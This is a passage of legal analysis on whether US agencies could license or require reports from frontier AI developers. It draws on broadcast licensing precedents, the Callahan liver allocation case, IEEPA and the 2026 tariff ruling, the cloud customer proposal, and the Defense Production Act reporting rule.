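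In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the Supreme Court held that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC must hear both before granting either. The majority reasoned that a hearing for Ashbacker after its competitor had received a permit would be worthless, because Ashbacker could win only by displacing that competitor. It derived the right to a hearing from the text of the Communications Act and took no position on which station deserved the frequency. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he thought the FCC had already compared the applications and that Congress had left the procedure to the agency.

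An agency can still use a general rule to limit who is eligible for a licence. After taking written and oral objections, the FCC decided that it would not license another television station to anyone who already had five. On the same day, it dismissed an application from Storer Broadcasting without a hearing. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co* (1956) upheld the limit, 7–2. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, that court's *Storer Broadcasting Company v. United States of America and Federal Communications Commission* (1956) explained that the limit was upheld because the refusal was not absolute, since an applicant could ask the FCC to waive or change the rule.

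In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court relied on the NBC and Storer decisions to uphold rules meant to spread media ownership more widely. The Court required only that the rules be a reasonable means to a public-interest goal the FCC was entitled to pursue.

If Congress passed a similar statute for AI, the licensing agency could use the *Storer* approach to set a minimum security standard. It could then reject developers that fell short without a hearing for each, as long as it considered requests for exceptions. *Ashbacker* would matter mainly if Congress capped the number of licences, because licensing one developer does not normally prevent the agency from licensing another.

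### Donated livers

Surgeons in the United States transplanted 32,322 organs from deceased donors in 2019, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, and close to 110,000 people were on waiting lists in July 2020. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 provided for a national network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, to manage allocation. A private non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, runs the network under a government contract. The network writes the allocation policies, and the Department of Health and Human Services oversees it.

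Hospitals used to offer a donated liver first to the sickest patients in the local donation area. In December 2018 the network adopted the Acuity Circles policy, which replaced those areas with distance from the donor's hospital. Advisory Board's *Liver transplant allocation rules are changing. Here's what you need to know* (2020) describes the policy as putting the sickest patients within 500 miles first. After receiving a critical comment, HHS asked the network whether and how the policy complied with the law, and the network replied the following March (OPTN 2019).

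Four patients and more than a dozen transplant hospitals sued to stop the change, objecting to both the policy and the way HHS had handled it. In *Callahan v. HHS* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided only one of these objections. It rejected the claim that an HHS regulation required the Secretary to send the policy to an advisory committee and publish it for public comment, and sent the rest of the case back to the trial court.

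The trial judge had refused to block the policy on the procedural claim but then suspended it during the appeal because the legal questions were serious and uncertain. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, two of the four patients had received livers by the time it reconsidered the case. In January 2020 the court again refused an injunction, and the policy took effect. Midpage's *Callahan v. United States Department of Health & Human Services*, a summary of a later ruling, reports that the court found the policy rational and within the agency's discretion, and rejected the patients' claim that the Constitution entitled them to more process.

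*Callahan* is a much weaker precedent for agency power than the radio cases. The appeals court interpreted HHS's own regulation and did not decide the scope of the 1984 Act. The dispute was also about the order of a waiting list that nobody could have joined without the system Congress set up.

### What an express licensing statute contains

The Communications Act has four elements that no federal statute supplies for frontier models, though some bills in Congress would add them.

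The most important feature of broadcast licensing is the express ban on broadcasting without a licence. Stations need the FCC's permission to operate, which gave the FCC its leverage over the networks. An agency that disliked an AI developer's contracts or security would have no comparable permission to withhold.

Congress also named the licensing body. Without that choice, several departments could claim to be the regulator of AI, and a court would have to ask why Congress would have wanted any of them to have the job. OSHA lost its vaccine case partly because the justices thought public health was outside its field.

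The Act's third element is a standard for decisions, the "public interest." The phrase is vague, but it required the FCC to compare the service that applicants would provide to listeners, and courts could check the FCC's decisions against it. The fourth element is a hearing, which lets an applicant answer objections before the FCC denies its application.

On its own, an agency could write a hearing procedure and perhaps a set of criteria, but it could not impose the ban or appoint itself as the licensing body. The organ statute has only part of this structure. Congress provided for a national network and an allocation system, but patients on the waiting list do not apply for a licence or get a hearing each time the network changes its priorities.

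### Would "public interest" survive today?

If Congress passed a law telling an agency to license frontier models "in the public interest", a developer could bring a nondelegation challenge, arguing that the statute itself gives away Congress's power to make law. In a major questions challenge, the developer would instead dispute the agency's reading of the statute.

Courts ask whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for failing this test, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the whole economy, with almost no standards.

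The Supreme Court kept the same test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in the first quarter of 2022. Challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount and had described who should benefit and which services qualify. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, cited the 1943 NBC decision with approval and repeated that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute that uses it.

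That helps a future AI statute, with some limits. Kagan also said that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power affects the entire national economy. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, accepted that "public interest" can be concrete enough for broadcast licences, because the government is allocating a limited supply of publicly owned airwaves. But he thought Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" before an agency may regulate an entire industry. AI models, unlike the airwaves, are not publicly owned or physically limited in number.

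A law would probably survive a court challenge if it covered only frontier models and stated its purpose, such as preventing models from helping people build biological weapons. The agency would then know what to look for, and a court could check whether the agency had looked for it. A law whose only standard was "public interest" would be at real risk, because a judge would have no surrounding text to help interpret the phrase.

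Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote that broad delegations are more troubling when the President cannot freely remove the agency's leaders. An independent AI commission might therefore face a challenge that the Commerce Department would not. He also wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, which would help a law aimed at foreign military threats.

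The Court also allowed the FCC to rely on a private company to estimate the subsidy fund's costs, because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC has the final say. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Callahan v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the liver patients had similarly complained that HHS left virtually all decisions to a private contractor. Under the Court's reasoning, an AI agency with a licensing statute could probably use private laboratories to evaluate models, provided that it made the licensing decision itself.

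The nondelegation doctrine could still become stricter. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, argues that the Court's precedents leave it free to strike down a delegation. But according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court seems to be losing interest in the doctrine, probably because the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* already address the majority's concerns. If that is right, an agency regulating AI should worry more about whether Congress has delegated the power to it than about whether the Constitution allows the delegation.

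### Do the radio cases still count?

The obvious objection to these precedents is that the radio cases predate the major questions doctrine, and all but the 1978 decision are about seventy to eighty years old. Justice Murphy's dissent in the NBC case resembles a modern major questions argument. He accepted that radio needed regulation and that the FCC's remedy might be a good one. But he thought that control over network contracts was a subject "of such scope and importance as to warrant explicit mention", and that the FCC had acted without "a clear mandate from the Congress". He also complained that it was using decisions about individual stations to reorganise an entire industry.

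A majority of today's justices might well agree with him about the network rules, because the rules were new, they forced large changes on established businesses, and the FCC relied on general clauses to defend them. The government's best answer would be that Congress had expressly authorized special rules for chain broadcasting, and that Frankfurter reached his conclusion by examining the Act and its history, four decades before *Chevron*.

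The objection is much weaker against the licence requirement itself, because Congress explicitly required broadcasters to have a licence rather than leaving that to be inferred from a vague clause. The five-station limit is an intermediate case. Congress did not choose the number, but limiting who may hold a licence is much closer to ordinary licensing than regulating network contracts is.

Whether or not the NBC decision has lost some of its strength, an agency seeking to license AI under existing law would first have to establish that it has licensing power. In the 1943 case, the justices agreed that the FCC had such a power but disagreed about how much more it could do with it.

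## Emergency economic powers: the tariff ruling and the cloud customer proposal

The FCC had power over the networks because Congress had authorised it to withhold licences. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) also mentions licences. It lets the President control a very wide range of business dealings, but only during a declared emergency and only when a foreign country or foreign person has an interest in the property involved.

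In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on IEEPA to propose that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models. Two years later the Supreme Court interpreted the same statute when it rejected President Trump's emergency tariffs. The cloud proposal still looks defensible, but IEEPA is a poor basis for licensing an American developer that serves American users.

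### How IEEPA works

The President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. All or a substantial part of the threat must come from abroad, and the President may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with that threat.

Presidents have rarely had trouble meeting these conditions. Since 1990 they have declared about 1.5 new emergencies a year under the Act. Dozens remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it.

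The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* sets out the President's powers in nine verbs, such as "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing, such as acquiring, using, importing and exporting. The powers apply to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The President may act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". In a typical sanctions programme, the President forbids dealings with a foreign bank, for example, and the Treasury Department licenses exceptions.

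A separate clause lets the President require anyone to keep full records of a transaction that the Act covers, and to report on it under oath "either before, during, or after the completion thereof". A company that disobeys risks a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Congress also exempted some things from the President's IEEPA powers, including most personal communications, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel. The exemption that matters most for AI is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stops the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as books and films. The Treasury at first read the exemption narrowly and claimed power over works that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. In 1994 Congress broadened the exemption, which now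 applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and lists CD-ROMs and news wire feeds among its examples.

It is unclear whether an AI model counts as informational material. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are information in the ordinary sense, and a developer can send them abroad as a file. But most of the statute's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, and people can't read weights that way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* treats the point as unsettled. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company raised the Berman argument in a June 2026 lawsuit over a federal order restricting two models. The argument seems stronger for a model's written answers than for its weights, because people read the answers.

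### Why "regulate" did not include tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most goods from China, and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

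In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The statute does not mention tariffs, and the government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the text.

Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports. The government conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so the power had to come from the statute.

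"Regulate" is a broad word, but the government could not name any other statute where it includes the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate trading in securities but may not tax it. When Congress lets the President impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" or "surcharge" and usually adds limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days. Roberts also pointed out that IEEPA applies the same verb to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the Act unconstitutional.

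Justice Kagan made a similar point. The statute's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine into 99 possible actions. Leaving aside the one in dispute, the other 98 all let the President restrict or control foreign transactions, and none raises revenue. She wrote that a tariff, unlike an import quota or quarantine, would not fit that pattern.

The government's most intuitive argument was that a President who may ban all imports from China must also be able to impose a tariff on them, which is a milder step. Justice Kavanaugh agreed in his dissent and thought it odd that the President could block every Chinese product but not impose a one-dollar tariff. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the Treasury.

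That reply does not rule out other conditions on foreign trade. A security standard or a compulsory test for AI models would regulate a company's conduct without raising revenue, so the government could still argue that its power to prohibit a foreign transaction includes the power to allow it on those conditions.

### Three votes for the major questions doctrine

Six justices joined the reading of "regulate", so lower courts must follow it. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's half century. They also cited the government's claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, far more than the $430 billion student loan plan. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts refused, as the Court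 had in the student loan case.

Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan had objected to the major questions doctrine in earlier cases and thought the government lost this one even without it. Jackson also consulted the congressional committee reports on IEEPA and its predecessor, which describe a power to control or freeze foreign property. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) divides the Court into three camps, made up of the justices in the majority who relied on the doctrine, the three who did not, and the dissenters.

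Even the justices who used the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress by requiring specific language before an official can exercise an extraordinary power. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context, and accepts that less obvious clues can show what Congress authorized. An agency might therefore persuade Barrett, but probably not Gorsuch, if several provisions together suggested it had a power over AI but none named that power.

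### Does the doctrine apply to foreign affairs?

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs because he thought Congress had authorized them clearly enough. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it in 1975 under an earlier statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". Congress copied those words into IEEPA two years later.

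Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs, where the Court had never applied it. The doctrine is meant partly to support the limits on how much power Congress may delegate, and those limits are looser in foreign affairs. It is also meant to reflect what Congress probably intended. Kavanaugh thought Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility abroad, so a court should read a broad foreign affairs statute as written.

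His best example was *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 case about the settlement that freed American hostages in Iran. President Reagan had suspended Americans' claims against Iran in US courts. The Court upheld the suspension, though it acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized it.

Gorsuch gave a narrower account of the same history. He accepted that the doctrine may have less force when the President and Congress share a power under the Constitution, as they do over the armed forces. He considered *Dames & Moore* such a case because the President had some power of his own to settle claims with foreign governments. The power to impose tariffs, by contrast, belongs to Congress alone. He also doubted that anyone could define the limits of "foreign affairs", since the Court had applied the doctrine to rules about climate change and COVID-19, which are both global problems.

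Roberts said less. He rejected the exception for tariffs but declined to decide about "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Kavanaugh's exception is persuasive for sanctions and embargoes, which presidents have long imposed under broad statutes. It is harder to accept for a measure that mostly restricts Americans at home, because almost any economic policy can have a foreign purpose. A President could say that licensing every large training run in the United States would help the country compete with China, and under a generous version of the exception, that might be enough to avoid the doctrine.

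In a footnote, Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not accept it in any area. He concluded that whether it applies there is at least an open question. The count is correct, but it helps the government only to a limited extent. Even where the doctrine does not apply, a President needs a statute that covers the action, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson ruled against the tariffs without using the doctrine.

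### The cloud customer proposal

Cloud companies rent out servers so that customers can run software without owning the machines, a service the industry calls "infrastructure as a service". Foreign hackers can rent American servers for an attack and quickly move to others, which makes them hard to trace. Someone who rents enough computing power can also train a large AI model.

The cloud customer proposal began with a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reports on foreign training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the department published for comment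 on 29 January, combined the two orders in one proposed rule.

Under the proposal, American providers and foreign resellers of their computing power would each have to run a programme to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records of them. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* adds that providers would certify their programmes every year and that the department could assess their compliance. A provider with good enough security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

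A provider would also have to report any transaction it knew of with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model, as quoted by JD Supra. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. This was a form of compute reporting, since the customer would not need permission to continue. But the department could also impose "special measures" after an investigation, prohibiting or restricting accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for people in a country where such use was widespread.

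The reporting duty applied to models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce would set and publish the technical threshold and update it as necessary. The threshold would probably have started from the 2023 order's interim figure of 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

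The rule does not appear to have taken effect. FR Tracker, a database that matches proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the reseller duties. But he renewed the emergency in March 2026, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the 2021 order among the steps taken to address it.

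IEEPA gives its powers to the President, so the Commerce Department needs a presidential order to use them. The 2021 order still supports the identity checks. The President could bring back the training reports with a new order, without action by Congress.

### How the proposal compares with the statute

| Proposed duty | Order behind it | Closest words in IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers and keep records | 2021 | "keep a full record" |
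| Report foreign training runs | 2023, since revoked | "furnish under oath, in the form of reports" |
| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023, since revoked | "regulate" transactions |
| Restrict or refuse particular foreign accounts | 2021 | "prevent or prohibit" |

The training report is the easiest of these duties to defend because the Act expressly provides for reports. The government would not have to infer the power from the word "regulate", as it tried to with tariffs. The reporting clause allows reports before a transaction is complete, so it would cover a run that the customer has booked but not started. The duty also raises no revenue, unlike a tariff.

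A challenger would have difficulty arguing that renting a server is a service and does not involve foreign "property", because the foreign customer has a contract with the provider and usually keeps data on the provider's machines. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review notes.

The major questions doctrine would probably not change the result either. Most companies that commented on an early outline in 2021 expected a burden, and some feared that foreign customers would move to providers abroad. These costs are much closer to ordinary compliance costs than to the stakes of the tariff case. This use of IEEPA is also less novel, since presidents have long used the Act to control what Americans may sell to particular foreigners.

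One weakness of the proposal is that Americans would have to identify themselves too, because a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without asking all of them. IEEPA lets the President demand information "otherwise necessary to enforce" its main powers, and this probably covers a basic nationality check. It would be a weaker basis for keeping detailed files on American customers.

Challengers could also dispute the link between the reports and the emergency. The 2015 emergency concerns malicious cyber activity, but if the Secretary set a threshold based only on training compute, providers would have to report models with no particular use in hacking. Challengers could then argue that the department was using a cyber emergency to monitor AI in general. The department could respond that large general-purpose models can usually write code and find flaws in it, which is a good argument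 where the most capable models are concerned. Reports aimed at biological weapons would have to be based on a different emergency.

### American developers and American users

Suppose the President declares an emergency over foreign misuse of AI and requires a licence for every training run above 10^26 operations. An American company wants to train a model on its own servers in Ohio and sell it only to Americans.

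The government would have to identify property in which a foreigner has an interest. It might point to the company's foreign shareholders, or to chips made in Taiwan. Although "any interest" is a broad phrase, the company owns the chips once it has paid for them, and a shareholder does not normally own the company's equipment. If links like these were enough, the President could use IEEPA to license almost any large business in the country.

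The government would very probably lose. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would ask for clear authorization of such a large and unfamiliar power, and the statute's text does not provide it. Kagan's approach leads to the same result, because all the actions on her list concern foreign transactions. The dissenters might not side with the government either, since Kavanaugh defended the tariffs partly on the ground that they did not apply to goods produced in America.

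IEEPA does not support a general duty to report domestic training runs either, because its information clause mainly covers foreign property and the transactions that the President may regulate under the Act.

The government has a stronger case for regulating sales across the border. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the President could create a partial licensing regime by requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to meet security standards before they sell in the United States. The tariff ruling does not preclude this, because IEEPA mentions licences and both conditions apply to foreign transactions. A large licence fee would be much harder to defend.

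The Berman Amendment could still block such a scheme if models or their answers count as informational materials. Partly for that reason, Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export-control law for cutting off foreigners' access to a model.

A condition on foreign sales can also affect Americans. When the Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, an American company, Anthropic withdrew them from all users. If the President made foreign sales depend on a test developers had to pass before training, a court might reasonably ask whether the real aim was to license domestic development.

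### What the tariff case did not settle

The Court did not decide how far the President may go in regulating imports by other means, or how closely judges may examine the emergency itself. The government argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency. The businesses argued that the tariffs did not deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat, but the majority did not need to address that argument. If courts will not examine whether a threat meets that standard, a President could declare an AI emergency fairly freely, limited mainly by the requirement of a foreign interest.

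Other security statutes may give the President more discretion. In 1976 the Court allowed President Ford to charge fees on imported oil under a trade law that let him "take such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that law from IEEPA because it gave the President broader discretion and because a neighbouring clause mentioned duties, so the 1976 decision still stands. But the eviction ban failed under a statute that also used "necessary", so an agency could not rely on that word alone.

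The justices also did not decide how to treat a national security statute that applies mainly to companies inside the United States. Kavanaugh wrote of national security and foreign policy together, which suggests that his exception might cover such a law. Gorsuch would ask whether the President has an independent constitutional power over the subject, and probably no such power covers a private American company training a commercial model.

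## Defence production law: the proposal to make AI developers report their computing power

The reporting clause in IEEPA applies only where a foreign country or a foreigner has an interest in the transaction. To get reports from American companies that train models in the United States, the Biden administration turned to the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which has no such condition. The Commerce Department used the DPA to survey AI developers in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would make them report every quarter. It apparently never finished the rule. The power behind the rule lasts until at least 11 December 2026, and it is probably the best basis in current law for compute reporting, a duty to tell the government about large training runs or computing clusters.

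Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the President could steer industry towards military needs. Three parts of the Act remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the President make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including section 705, which deals with information. Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" over the years, and it now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

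### What section 705 allows

Section 705, codified under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". These powers include requiring reports and records, inspecting premises and property, and taking sworn testimony. He may use them on "any person" as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that they cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

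Before an inquiry can proceed, a competent authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the order would be in contempt. The court order matters far more than the fine to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

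If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it submits unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. Developers still have some reason to worry, because the President decides when the exception applies.

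### The usual surveys

President Obama delegated the information power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it normally sends companies a questionnaire after the Defense Department, NASA or another agency asks for a study of an industry or technology. Most surveys cover employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, and some add a few questions for the agency that requested the study.

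BIS still runs such surveys. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturers to learn which costs and delays are holding back industrial 3D printing in defence supply.

### From the executive order to the proposal

In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" would file one set. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would file the other, giving the cluster's location and total computing power.

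The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding software flaws for cyberattacks. A model with these abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

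On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed to turn the one-time survey into a permanent reporting duty and gave the public a month to comment.

Some commenters wanted the proposal to go further. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. He asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports so that they reflected developers' safety testing more accurately. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry to track large collections of chips.

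President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued a final rule. In February 2026, the FR Tracker database still listed no final version of the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The missing entry is weak evidence by itself that BIS never finalised the rule, but it fits with the revocation.

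BIS kept its power to collect reports after the revocation ended the instruction to do so. It had cited both Biden's order and the 2012 delegation, which is still in effect. It could therefore send AI developers another survey without a new order from the President, but it would need one to collect reports on foreign cloud customers. To revive the quarterly rule, BIS would be wise to publish a new proposal, since the old one was written largely to carry out the revoked order.

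### What BIS proposed

A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conduct any AI training run using more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines were connected by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

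BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It excluded "sparsity", a technique that inflates chips' advertised speed by letting them skip some of the arithmetic. BIS kept the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and planned a separate survey for them.

The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It applied whether or not the company sold anything to the government. It covered "any" training run above the threshold, regardless of whether the model was dangerous, so a developer that used 10^26 operations to train a weather model would also have had to send a notification.

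Notifications would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification, unless it asked for and received more time to clarify.

BIS's questions had to cover at least these subjects:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it
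- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they are protected
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, and what the company did in response
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns

When BIS published the proposal, it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The figure may be low for a company with many models and test results to report, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

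### Two training runs on the same hardware

Two hypothetical American companies each own 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, but both companies get 40% of that speed in practice.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum of the cluster | 2 × 10^19 operations a second | 2 × 10^19 operations a second |
| Actual speed in training | 8 × 10^18 operations a second | 8 × 10^18 operations a second |
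| Length of the run | 180 days | 120 days |
| Total operations | about 1.24 × 10^26 | about 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Must it notify BIS? | Yes | No |

Neither cluster meets the cluster threshold, because each has only a fifth of the required computing power. Company A has to notify BIS because of the length of its training run. If it plans to start on 1 August, it must give notice on 15 April, since the start date falls within the next six months. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due by 31 May. Company A can start training in August even if BIS has not read the answers.

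The developer would keep filing each quarter while the training run continued. It would then have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report, even if it never trained another model of that size.

Company B reports nothing, though it might still have the better model if its data or training methods are better. Company A might try to stay below the reporting threshold by dividing its work. BIS defined training to include both the initial phase and later fine-tuning, but didn't make clear whether a developer has to add together the computing power used in each. A final rule would have needed to settle this.

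### The case for the rule

The text of section 705 supports the government's position. It expressly mentions reports, regulations and "any person", so BIS would not have to infer the power to require reports from a vaguer word. The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" is also the kind of flexible language that still gives an agency some discretion after *Loper Bright*.

BIS gave a plausible reason for needing the information. Manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software, and BIS expected frontier models to make these products more capable. The government therefore needs to know which companies are building such models, and whether the models are reliable enough to put in a weapon and secure enough that an enemy can't steal or sabotage them. If it finds a shortage or a weakness, it can consider supporting production under other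 parts of the Act.

The major questions doctrine is a weaker threat here than in most of the cases described so far. The rule would have covered at most 15 companies at first, and it would not have stopped any of them from training or selling a model. Section 705 is old, but BIS uses it regularly. *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow's 2026 essay for the Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. That might make a judge more suspicious of the Act, but Grabow's objection is to subsidies for favoured industries, and the reporting rule provides none.

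### The case against it

A developer's best argument is that BIS was proposing permanent oversight rather than a survey. Surveys usually study one industry at one time, but the proposed rule had no end date. The last subject it covered was also open-ended, although the statute requires an official to define the scope of an inquiry before it begins. BIS also planned to rely on its existing paperwork clearance for industrial surveys, which a court might think too narrow for quarterly reporting.

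This argument has merit but probably would not defeat the whole rule. Congress allowed the President to require reports "by regulation", and a regulation normally applies until somebody changes it. The studies Congress mentioned in 2003 are only one use of the power. But a court might well strike out the open-ended questions or make BIS explain each one.

A company that has never sold to the Pentagon could also object that it isn't part of the defence industry, and that the government is using a supply statute to monitor software used by the general public. The words "any person" in the statute answer the first objection. A study of industrial capacity would also be of little use if it left out companies that could become suppliers.

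The second half, that the information must serve the administration of the Act, is harder for BIS to satisfy. Questions about theft of a model or its reliability in military equipment easily meet it. BIS also wanted test results on whether a model could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon, arguing that these would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger. This connection to the Act is less direct, and a judge could suspect that BIS's real interest was public safety. But the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so that suspicion might not matter much.

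Developers could also object to being forced to disclose this information. Some of the answers would be valuable trade secrets, and the confidentiality rule has an exception for the President. A First Amendment claim would be difficult because the government routinely collects facts from companies and these reports would not normally be public. The claim would be stronger against a question about the company's opinion of its model's risks than against one about how many chips it has.

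The condition about existing data could matter more as the government learns about AI in other ways. If another agency already had a developer's test results under a voluntary agreement, BIS would have to explain why they were inadequate before demanding them again. The FTC can also demand reports from companies for consumer protection purposes.

No court appears to have ruled on the 2024 survey or the proposal. A survey like the 2024 one would very probably survive a challenge. The main parts of the proposed quarterly rule would more likely than not survive too, but its broadest questions would be most at risk.

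### Reporting a test and running one

BIS would have required companies to report the results of "any" red-team testing they had done, but it did not propose to require testing. A developer that had tested its model for help with biological weapons but never for self-replication would have had to report only the biological weapons results. Careless developers would therefore have had less to report than careful ones, and the rule might have discouraged testing.

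The government could argue that BIS can order the missing test, because surveys often make companies produce figures they don't already have, such as the number of employees in a certain role. But an employee count describes something that already exists, while a red-team exercise is an experiment that may take specialists weeks and may involve building dangerous tools to see whether the model can help. Section 705 doesn't mention conducting experiments, and only an ambitious reading of "require such reports" would include them.

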